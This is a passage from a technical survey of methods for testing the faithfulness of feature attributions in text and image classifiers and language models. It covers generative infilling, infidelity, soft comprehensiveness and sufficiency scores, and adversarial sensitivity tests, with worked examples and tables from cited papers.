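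The paper's definition of faithfulness requires training of this kind, a condition it calls validity. It also requires agreement, which means that the attribution predicts the effects of the changes used in the test. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the model's raw score for an output token, $\hat\Delta$ the change predicted from the attribution, and $\xi$ the permitted error, then the condition is

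$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

Steerling-8B scores each input token by how much the output changes when that token is masked. Agreement between the scores and the effect of masking is therefore automatic for single tokens, but not for groups. If either "great" or "liked" is enough to support a verdict, masking just one changes little, so both get scores near zero. Adding the scores then predicts almost no change when both are masked, although the verdict may change substantially. Training on masked text satisfies validity in this case, but not agreement.

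## Can removed features be replaced with realistic content?

Unlike training on masked inputs, realistic replacement can help explain a classifier that is already in use, because it alters the test inputs and leaves the classifier unchanged. The tester removes the highlighted features, has a second model fill the gap with plausible content, and runs the classifier on the result. The replacement is meant to keep the altered input within the distribution the classifier was trained on.

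Some researchers use realistic replacements to compute attributions, as in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), while others use them to test attributions, as *IBO* (2024) does for microscope images of tissue.

### Averaging over many fillings

A gap usually has several plausible fillings, and the task model may respond differently to each. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average over them. Let $x_{-R}$ be the input without the highlighted features $R$, $u$ a possible filling, and $p(u \mid x_{-R})$ the probability that the filler gives it. The output without $R$ is then

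$$\bar f(x_{-R}) = \sum_u p(u \mid x_{-R})\, f(x_{-R}, u)$$

Comprehensiveness becomes $f(x) - \bar f(x_{-R})$.

One method fills the gap left by a removed token using BERT, a model that predicts hidden words. In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with an empty padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. BERT's predictions for the gap include "a", which leaves the probability at 0.977, and "not", which lowers it to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so "not" lowers the average weighted by BERT's probabilities by about 0.001.

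A single filling can give a very different score. Suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that "The ending was terrible" is negative, and a filler generates three replacements for "terrible".

| Filling | Filler's probability | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| terrible | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| long | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The average confidence is 0.05 + 0.285 + 0.12 = 0.455, so comprehensiveness is about 0.50. Using only the most likely filling would give 0.85, while using one filling drawn at random could give 0.85, 0.35 or 0. Random draws give the right value on average, but a single draw can be far off for a given text.

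Averaging over every possible filling takes a lot of computation. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so two gaps can be filled in about 900 million ways. Kim and colleagues skip fillings with a probability below 0.00001. When they test attributions, they draw one filling per word and stop after replacing 20% of the text, because BERT was trained to fill gaps while most of the text was visible.

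### Five ways to remove words

Hase and colleagues compared averaging with four simpler ways to remove words. For SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (film reviews), they trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten random seeds each. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in one of these ways:

- blocking the transformer's attention to the removed tokens
- replacing them with [MASK]
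- deleting them, which shortens the text
- setting their embeddings to zero
- averaging over fillings from BERT, or from RoBERTa for the RoBERTa classifiers.

Every method removes the same tokens, so Hase and colleagues take lower accuracy as a sign that the altered text is further off-distribution. Blocking attention and using [MASK] worked best. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 points. Averaging over fillings was often more than ten points worse than the best method. It was also over ten times slower, even with only ten fillings per text, and using up to 100 did not improve its results.

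This result is surprising, because averaging is the only one of the five that produces ordinary-looking text. The reason is probably that fluent text can contain evidence for the wrong label. When 80% of a review is missing, the filler has to invent most of it, and it may write a complaint where the original had praise. A classifier that correctly labels the new text "negative" is then counted as wrong. In SNLI, changing one word can have the same effect. "A man plays a guitar" implies "A man plays an instrument", but not if the filler changes "instrument" to "violin". A [MASK] token adds no such misleading evidence, so the model can still use the remaining words.

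Accuracy therefore depends on both how familiar the altered text is and whether it still supports the original label. It can also be high on very strange text if the strange parts have little effect on the model's predictions. The comparison is a reasonable guide to choosing between [MASK] and zeros, since neither adds new content, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the averaged fillings were off-distribution.

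### When the filler restores the evidence

A filler can also be too good at its job. "The film was ___, I loved it" invites "great", and if "great" was the original word, the test has removed nothing. Let $q$ be the probability that the filler gives to the original word, and $f_{\text{other}}$ the task model's average confidence over all other fillings. Then

$$f(x) - \bar f(x_{-R}) = (1-q)\,\big[f(x) - f_{\text{other}}\big]$$

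The score can't exceed $1-q$. If the filler assigns "great" a probability of $q = 0.9$, the word's comprehensiveness is at most 0.1, even for a classifier that uses no other word.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) pairs "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with a sentence about preparing cars for racing. The balloons are why the sentences contradict each other. But each word's score is close to zero, because BERT, given the rest of the pair, predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.9877 and "balloons" with 0.9628. The scores stayed close to zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights three times. Across three datasets, BERT's first guess was the original word between 49% and 65% of the time.

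Hiding all three words together would make them harder to restore, so the problem should be smaller for tests that remove a whole highlight. Some of it would remain, because "I loved it" still suggests a positive word wherever the gap is.

The task model may have relied on "balloons" even if the word was easy to guess. A predictable word adds little information to the rest of the text, but this is a fact about the language rather than the model, so it doesn't justify the low scores.

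The choice of filler also affects which attribution method scores best. Pham and colleagues compared ordinary leave-one-out attributions with attributions averaged over BERT's fillings. They removed words in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Dataset and test | Averaging over fillings | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
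| SST-2, words replaced by BERT | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. Kim and colleagues reported that averaging over BERT's suggested replacements was better than leave-one-out, but their test also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues used ROAR (remove and retrain) and found leave-one-out slightly better after removing 10% of words, with no significant difference at 20% or 30%. A tester should at least avoid a filler that one of the competing methods uses.

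They also question whether small removals need a filler. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by one to five points on their three datasets, while deleting about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26. Realistic filling can therefore help most when many words are missing, but that is also when there is the least context for choosing replacements.

### Rewriting text to change the label

Some fillers are designed to change the label rather than produce the most likely content. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use one to test autoregressive language models, which predict text one token at a time. They call the filler an editor and the task model a predictor.

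1. Train the editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked. Each example shows the masked text and its label, followed by the complete original, which the editor learns to write out.
2. Run the predictor on a new text and note its first and second choices of label.
3. Use an attribution method to score how much each token favoured the first choice over the second.
4. Mask the top 10% of tokens and have the editor rewrite the text to fit the second label.
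5. If the prediction doesn't change to that label, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method scores better if the editor needs fewer masked tokens. The predictor was Gemma-2b, either fine-tuned for the task or in an off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions. The editors were GPT-J and two sizes of Pythia, which are also autoregressive.

To check whether the edits were on-distribution, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable each text was according to the predictor. They counted a text as off-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of a sample of 200 original texts, so about 1% of ordinary texts should fail. The table gives the share of altered SST-2 texts that failed when the tokens to alter were chosen by leave-one-out.

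| Replacement | Fine-tuned predictor | Off-the-shelf predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Editor: Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Editor: Pythia-2.8B | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Editor: GPT-J | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| Deletion | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 62.6% |

For the off-the-shelf model, the editors' text is clearly more ordinary. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute them to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to changes in style. But a model that can no longer recognize ordinary English can't reliably detect strange text either, so the 0.5% figure doesn't show that a review full of mask tokens is in-distribution for the fine-tuned model.

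The attribution methods ranked similarly with all three editors, whichever predictor was tested. With the other replacements, the rankings agreed for the fine-tuned predictor but not for the off-the-shelf one. The next table gives results for 200 SST-2 reviews with Pythia-1.4B as the editor. "Masked" is the average share of tokens masked before the label changed or the test reached 50%, and "changed" is the share of labels that changed. Gradient norm scores a token by the size of its gradient, and KernelSHAP is related to LIME and based on game theory.

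| Attribution method | Fine-tuned: masked | Fine-tuned: changed | Off-the-shelf: masked | Off-the-shelf: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 34.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 56.5% | 40.8% | 29.5% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 43.6% | 28.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 44.7% | 23.5% |
| Random | 44.6% | 22.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% |

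Gradient norm and leave-one-out did well on the fine-tuned model, but their lead over random shrank on the off-the-shelf model. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four classes, no method consistently beat random for the off-the-shelf model. Integrated gradients may be better than these results suggest, because the calculation used only five points along the path.

Even when the replacement text is realistic, a changed label is weak evidence about any single highlight. If the goal is a negative review, the editor can replace "a" with "terrible". The label then changes because of the added word, and "a" looks important although the predictor never relied on it. On long film reviews from IMDB, with GPT-J as the editor and the off-the-shelf predictor, random highlights changed 55.5% of labels, compared with 46.0% for leave-one-out and 44.0% for gradient norm.

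The editor also writes out the whole text, not just the missing words. Its training encourages it to copy the visible words, but the format doesn't guarantee this, so a tester should check that those words are unchanged. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the predictor to change the label, and that generating long texts takes a lot of computation.

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) do something similar with photographs. They repaint the highlighted patches with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using the name of the classifier's second-choice class as the prompt. A change counts only if the classifier switches to that class, which excludes the unrelated predictions that masks often cause. They repaint at most half the image, because the generator often just adds another object when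 it has more room.

To check that the repainted area caused the change, Cohen and colleagues also compute a new attribution for the second-choice class. They give more credit if its top patches lie in the repainted area or already supported that class. But the new attribution comes from the method under test, so a bad method can distort its own check. Their test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad on convolutional networks, while simpler replacements favoured SmoothGrad. They explain the difference by saying that SmoothGrad's scattered highlights pushed images off-distribution under the simpler replacements. Scattered highlights could also put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage in their test, since a new object is easier to paint into one compact region.

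### Refilling images without adding evidence

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, try to stop the filler from supplying evidence for the original class. Their test, FUD, keeps the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and refills the rest, so it resembles a sufficiency test. The filler is a diffusion model, as in GOAR. FUD replaces the removed pixels with noise, which the model gradually turns into a realistic image. After every step, FUD resets the kept pixels to their original values.

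Near the end, FUD adds a push away from the predicted class. If $x_t$ is the partly restored image and $y$ the predicted class, the removed pixels move in the direction

$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t)$$

The first term, from the diffusion model, makes the image more realistic. The second, from the task model's gradient, makes the task model less confident in $y$. FUD uses the second term only for the last 5% of the steps, because the task model's gradient is uninformative while the image is mostly noise. The tester repeats the process with more pixels removed and records the confidence in $y$. If the confidence stays high, the attribution has found the important pixels.

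Zhu and colleagues tested eleven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They checked the refilled images with a detector meant to distinguish altered images from normal ones. A score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Blended fill from ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
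| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD's images are harder to detect than black masks, but they can still be distinguished from real images. On ResNet-50, Rong and colleagues' blended fill achieves most of the same improvement without a generative model.

Confidence also fell more steadily as pixels disappeared. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if confidence falls at every step and near 0 if there is no trend. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, τ was 0.22 with black pixels and 0.69 with FUD. A steady decline is easier to interpret, but a test that produces one can still rank the methods wrongly.

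Zhu and colleagues also cite the refilled images' similarity to the originals as evidence of quality. After FUD refilled the half of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked lowest, structural similarity to the original was 0.948, where 1 means identical. This high similarity could equally mean that the filler put back much of what the test was meant to remove. Integrated gradients tend to highlight scattered pixels, so a good filler can reconstruct most gaps from neighbouring pixels. The push away from the predicted class is meant to prevent this, but it works only through the task model's gradient and only near the end.

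That push resembles an adversarial perturbation, a change chosen with the model's gradients to alter its output, so the filler itself may lower the model's confidence, whether or not the removed features mattered. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial effects would destabilise the score if they kept only the unimportant pixels, which is one reason they test only in the other direction.

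The ranking depends heavily on the test. The attribution method ISA came first of the eleven in a standard test that inserts pixels into a blank image, but tenth under FUD. The comparison doesn't show which test is right. The published scores also include no random ranking, so it is unclear whether the lowest-scoring methods beat chance. FUD took about four seconds per image for each attribution method, or roughly 12 hours for all eleven on 1,000 images. The diffusion model needs training only once for each kind of data.

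### Checking the filler's own influence

A model that fills in removed content can be trained in a way that creates the result a tester hopes to find. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, study models that flag crimes and accidents in security footage. They describe each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, remove part of the graph, and use a diffusion model to regenerate the detector's input. If they trained the diffusion model to make removals of relevant content look different, it could produce a large effect regardless of what the detector relied on. They therefore train it only to reconstruct the original input, and compare each removal with the removal of the same number of random graph nodes.

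Removing the chains that lead to outcomes changed all six detectors' scores far more than random removal did, although both altered the input by about the same amount. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained the generator to exaggerate differences, the scores instead tracked how much the input had changed.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's control doesn't completely remove the second model's influence. A separate network converts the graph into instructions for the generator, and that network's training still pushes relevant removals away from the original. Without that training, relevant and random removals had indistinguishable effects on the detectors. They therefore interpret their scores as dependence on the content that the graph controls, rather than as the effect of cleanly removing a concept from the video.

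## Can features be weakened or disturbed instead of removed?

Testers can make smaller changes to the features, such as adding noise to them or zeroing part of each token's embedding. This avoids the second model that realistic replacement needs, which can restore the missing evidence or add its own. Testers then run the unchanged task model on the altered input and check whether its output changes as the attribution implies.

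### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in 2019. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a numerical prediction. Let $I$ be the amounts subtracted from the features, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses, and let $\phi$ be the attribution. Multiplying each score by the amount subtracted from its feature, and adding up the results, gives a predicted fall in the output, $I^\top\phi$. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better:

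$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a model multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, and both equal 1. The gradient gives each feature a score of 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each a score of 0.5.

| Subtracted from each feature | Actual fall | Predicted by gradient | Predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
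| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 (both removed) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the small change, the squared gap is 0.0001 for the gradient and 0.0081 for integrated gradients. For complete removal, it is 1 for the gradient and 0 for integrated gradients. The better attribution therefore depends on the size of the disturbance.

Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods each minimise infidelity for a particular disturbance. The table does not account for whether a method has already multiplied its scores by the feature values.

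| Disturbance | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | Plain gradient |
| Setting one feature to zero | Leave-one-out |
| Replacing the whole input with a baseline | Any whose scores add up to the total change, such as integrated gradients |
| Removing random groups, weighted as in game theory | Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates |

The choice of disturbance therefore largely determines which method scores best, so Shanklin and colleagues treat the distribution of disturbances as something the tester must specify.

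One can also find the attribution with the lowest infidelity directly, by fitting a linear regression of output changes on disturbances. On handwritten digits, with a randomly varying baseline, this attribution had an infidelity of 0.51, compared with 4.12 for plain gradients and 2.75 for integrated gradients. It necessarily scores best, because it is chosen to minimise infidelity. A more informative result is that SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of plain gradients from 4.12 to 1.84 and that of integrated gradients from 2.75 to 1.52. On larger photographs, where the disturbance removed square patches, smoothing changed the scores of these two methods by only about 0.01.

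Yeh and colleagues also checked infidelity against human judgement. They trained two classifiers on images that combined a picture of a bird or frog with a caption, one to rely on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then used attributions to guess which half a classifier relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the lowest-infidelity attribution, and between 47% and 53% with three standard methods. But each percentage comes from only 32 answers, so the standard methods differed by one or two answers, and all were close to guessing. The disturbance in this study removed one half of the image at a time, which matched the question people were asked. The result supports infidelity when the disturbance matches the question, but it is little evidence about other disturbances.

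### What small disturbances can miss

Infidelity has an advantage over most removal tests because the attribution doesn't decide how the input changes. It tests every attribution method on the same disturbed inputs, so none can score better by producing stranger ones.

Infidelity depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. For a linear model, an attribution that triples every correct score ranks the features perfectly, but its infidelity is four times that of an attribution of all zeros. Attention weights and many heatmaps are not meant to predict the size of a change in the model's output, so testing them fairly requires choosing a scale first.

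Small noise also keeps the input close to the original, but it may reveal little about why the model made its prediction. If noise barely changes a confident classifier's output, an attribution of all zeros will get a nearly perfect infidelity score, even though removing one word might change the prediction. Larger disturbances can reveal that dependence, but they again risk producing off-distribution inputs.

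### Directed Prediction Change

Infidelity is slow to compute because it relies on random sampling. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) used 640 model evaluations per explanation on images of skin lesions, because smaller samples gave unstable results. They propose a test without random sampling that adapts the usual procedure of replacing features with baseline values in order of importance.

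The usual procedure can penalise correct gradients. Suppose a loan model's score is twice the applicant's income, measured so that the average income is 0, and an applicant has an income of −1. The gradient is 2, which is correct because more income would raise the score. Removing the feature by replacing −1 with the average raises the score by 2. Under the usual test, this counts as an error, because removing a feature with a high positive attribution is supposed to lower the score. Integrated gradients pass the test because they give income an attribution of −2, reflecting that this applicant's income lowers the score relative to the average.

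Directed Prediction Change takes account of the direction in which the feature moved. Let $a_i$ be the attribution, $\Delta x_i$ the change in the feature and $\Delta f$ the change in the output, with each change measured as the new value minus the old one. Apart from a sign convention, the score for one step is

$$\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\Delta x_i)\cdot\Delta f$$

In the loan example, all three factors are positive, so the step now counts in favour of the gradient. For an image patch, the test sums the attributions and the changes across the patch before taking their signs.

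Iselborn and colleagues evaluated 4,744 explanations of models trained on skin images and credit records. Under the usual test, gradients did only slightly better than random scores, even for linear models, where the gradient is exactly right. In neural networks, integrated gradients also did worse under this test without the multiplication by feature values. That version did better under the new test, and the improvement was larger on credit records than on images.

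Directed Prediction Change needed 40 model evaluations per explanation of a skin image, and the average running time fell from 4,925 seconds to 594. The saving depends on how many attributions the tester compares. Infidelity can reuse one set of 640 outputs for every attribution of the same image, whereas Directed Prediction Change follows each attribution's own ranking and needs new outputs each time. With more than 16 attributions of the same image, infidelity could therefore require fewer evaluations.

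Iselborn and colleagues say that their test measures the same property as infidelity under small noise, but the two can give different results for nonlinear models. If $f(x)=x^2$ and $x=1$, the gradient is positive, which correctly indicates that a slight decrease in $x$ lowers the output. Replacing 1 with a baseline of −2 raises the output from 1 to 4, so the new test marks the gradient as wrong. The test is a quick check on the direction of an effect, but it doesn't keep the inputs on-distribution, because the replacements accumulate until the inputs consist mostly of baseline values.

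### Dropping part of each token

Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency also treat all highlighted features alike. If a tester removes the top 20% of tokens, a token that scored 0.9 and one that scored 0.5 are both removed entirely. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) propose "soft" versions that randomly zero part of each token's embedding, by an amount that depends on the token's score. For a token with a score of 0.8 and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, soft sufficiency would keep about 800 numbers and soft comprehensiveness would zero about 800. Across several text tasks, they found that the soft versions were more consistent than the originals at giving better scores to more faithful attributions.

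Zhao and Shan adapted the scores to text-generating models in 2024. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, set out the formulas. Let $x_i$ be a token's embedding and $s_i$ its attribution score, between 0 and 1. The disturbed embedding is

$$x_i' = e_i x_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 with probability $s_i$ and 0 otherwise. This tends to keep the important tokens. To remove them instead, the test uses the probability $1-s_i$.

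The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the disturbance. If these are $p_j$ and $p'_j$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary, the Hellinger distance between them is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\Big[\sum_j \big(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{p'_j}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ be the distances after keeping and removing the important tokens, and $D_0$ the distance after zeroing every embedding. The two normalised scores are

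$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both, unlike in the original definition of sufficiency.

In an invented example, a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and "negative" 0.1. Zeroing every embedding makes the two probabilities equal, so $D_0$ is 0.325. When only the important tokens are kept, the probability of "positive" is 0.8, so the distance is 0.100 and Soft-NS is 0.69. When the important tokens are removed, the probability of "positive" is 0.6, so the distance is 0.255 and Soft-NC is 0.79.

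### Unequal amounts of retained text

Huang and Chan object that these scores don't compare attribution methods fairly. If an attribution gives every feature a high value, the sufficiency test keeps more of the text, so the output may stay closer to the original even if the attribution ranks the features wrongly.

Huang and Chan showed this with Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB film reviews. The table shows six of the eight methods they compared. Value zeroing measures the effect of zeroing one token's representation at a time. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention.

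| Attribution | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second of the eight because they kept the most words.

The proposed correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average equals a target $\pi$. If a text has $m$ tokens, the condition is

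$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The order is the same, but the first method keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second only 1.07. With a target of 50%, the correction leaves the first set unchanged and takes the square root of each score in the second, so the two sets become identical. Huang and Chan call the corrected scores π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. They calculate each for 19 targets from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under a curve.

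With the correction, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency on the IMDB reviews for both language models, Llama and Mistral. Value zeroing rose from last place to near the top. The original ranking therefore resulted largely from how much text each method kept.

The corrected comprehensiveness score is less convincing. On short film reviews from SST-2, random attributions ranked first of nine methods for one of the two models and second for the other. With a larger Llama model, random attributions averaged 0.377 across five datasets, slightly above integrated gradients at 0.366. Equalising the amount of text makes the comparison fairer, but the test may still fail to distinguish useful attributions from random ones.

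Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for all three models. But Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers it used by trying several settings and keeping the one that scored best on these same tests, so its lead may partly reflect that tuning. The corrected test needs no retraining but takes considerable computation. With 15 random samples at each of the 19 targets, each score needs 285 disturbed inputs for every text and attribution.

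### Are partly dropped embeddings on-distribution?

Zhao and Shan argue for soft scores because completely removing tokens produces inputs unlike the training data. Partial removal leaves more of the original signal in place. Some models were also trained with a mild version of it. BERT's training, for example, included dropout, which randomly zeroed a tenth of the values from its embedding layer.

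But soft scores can zero most of an embedding, leaving a vector that matches no token in the vocabulary. Hase and colleagues found that zeros often hurt BERT more than [MASK] does, which is a reason to doubt that zeroing only part of an embedding is safer.

The version for text-generating models may remove whole tokens instead of weakening them. Huang and Chan's formula makes one random choice per token, so each disturbed text contains some intact tokens and some that are entirely zero. The attribution affects how often each token is zeroed, but every input is still a text with masked words.

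In their own results on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, corrected comprehensiveness averaged between 1.56 and 2.40 for one model, depending on the attribution. Any value above 1 means that the partly zeroed prompt moved the output further from the original than a completely zeroed one did. Losing information can't easily explain this. The completely zeroed prompt may happen to give an answer close to the original, or the partly zeroed prompts may confuse the model.

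Huang and Chan acknowledge that the disturbed embeddings may differ from natural text. They also ran a version that reuses the attention weights from the original text, so the disturbance can't redirect the model's attention. This better isolates the tokens' content, but it combines attention from one input with content from another, which the model never does in normal use.

By the standard in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, partly dropped embeddings would make a valid test only if training had prepared the model for them, for example by including them. Ordinary language models don't clearly meet that condition. The better argument for soft scores is that they use the full range of attribution scores and don't need an arbitrary cut-off.

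### Current tests for large language models

Recent papers on attributions for large language models use several of these approaches. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses Soft-NC and Soft-NS. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses infidelity, ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and a test that replaces the top-ranked tokens in turn. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) blocks attention to selected tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops.

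Of these, the attention-blocking experiment has the clearest control. Lan and colleagues hid up to 20% of the tokens in 350 question-answering passages without changing the other tokens' positions. They measured how much the wording of the new answers overlapped with the originals, and compared the results of hiding the least influential tokens first and hiding the most influential first. A random ranking should give a difference near zero, and it gave −0.006. Their method scored 0.315, and AttnLRP, a more complex gradient-based method, scored 0.323. The test clearly separated both methods from chance, although hiding tokens this way may still produce an unfamiliar state inside the model.

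Walker and Ewetz tested whether attributions improve when they trace the prompt's influence through the text the model has already generated. This change improved five existing methods in every comparison on their removal tests. Two of those methods themselves replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which gives them an advantage over the other three. That advantage can't explain the improvement, because each comparison used the same method with and without the change. But the published results include no random ranking, so they don't show how far each method was from chance.

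The results of the other two papers warrant more caution. Shilpika and colleagues used only seven prompts, and note that an infidelity score depends on the strength of the disturbance and the scale of the output. Scores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected soft scores, so differences in how much text each attribution kept could have affected their comparison.

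None of the four papers tests faithfulness by retraining. ROAR (remove and retrain) needs many training runs, and repeating a large language model's general training even once takes more computation than most researchers have. As *EvalAttAI* (2023) points out, the test would also run on a model with different parameters, so even with unlimited computation it would not show why the original model produced a particular response, which is what these papers investigate. Fine-tuning a copy once on masked text, as Zheng and colleagues do for smaller models, would take far less computation, but the tester would still have to show that the copy relies on the same parts of the prompt as the original.

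## What do small adversarial changes to the highlighted features show?

Adversarial tests, like random-noise tests, run on the unmodified task model. But they use the model's gradients to search for a small, damaging change instead of drawing one at random, so they can find a dependence that random noise would miss.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, use adversarial changes to test attributions. If the highlighted features matter, a small change to them alone should be enough to flip the prediction. If the other features don't matter, it should take a large change to them alone to flip it. They measure how large a change is needed in each case, as counterparts of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

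They wanted to avoid choosing a replacement value. They prove that a feature that already equals the replacement value has no effect on a removal test, however much the model relies on it. If a test paints pixels black, for example, the pixels of a black dog will seem irrelevant. Integrated gradients with a black baseline have the same problem because they give every black pixel a score of zero. An adversarial change can brighten those pixels. In one example, the black area at the upper left of a handwritten 7 matters because filling it in would turn the digit into a 9.

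### Finding the smallest change that flips a prediction

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, adapted the test to text. They change the tokens' embeddings, since a word can't change by a small amount. Let $e(x)$ be the embeddings of text $x$, $R$ the highlighted tokens, $\delta$ the change, $\hat y(\cdot)$ the class the model predicts and $y$ its original prediction. The score, which they call sensitivity, is

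$$\epsilon_R = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_F \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat y(e(x)+\delta) \ne y \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every token } i \notin R$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one number by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives a norm of 0.5. A lower $\epsilon_R$ is better, because it means a smaller change to the highlighted tokens flips the prediction.

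Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large network, so Yin and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD) and a binary search.

1. Choose a radius, which is the largest change allowed.
2. Use the gradient to move the highlighted tokens' embeddings in a direction that lowers confidence in $y$.
3. If the total change now exceeds the radius, shrink it to fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 steps.
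5. Try a smaller radius if the prediction flipped and a larger one if it didn't. If 2 works and 1 fails, for example, try 1.5 next.

The result is an upper bound on the smallest change that works, since the search may have missed a smaller one. Other algorithms can prove that no change below a certain size will work, but their bounds are often loose, and Hsieh and colleagues found the algorithms too slow.

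Yin and colleagues repeat the search with the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens highlighted and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

The test needs no training, but with ten rounds of binary search, five highlight sizes and 100 steps per round, it would take up to 5,000 gradient calculations for each attribution of each text.

### What the test rewards in a linear model

A linear model shows how this test differs from removal. Let the score be $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with a positive prediction when it is above zero. To bring a positive score down to zero by changing only the features in a set $S$, the changes must satisfy

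$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i \delta_i = -f(x)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side can't be larger in magnitude than $\|w_S\|\,\|\delta\|$, where $w_S$ is the list of weights in $S$. The change must therefore be at least $f(x)/\|w_S\|$. It reaches this minimum when each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so

$$\epsilon_S = \frac{f(x)}{\|w_S\|}$$

Take a model with weights (3, 1) and an input of (0.2, 2). The score is 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6.

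| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Value | 0.2 | 2 |
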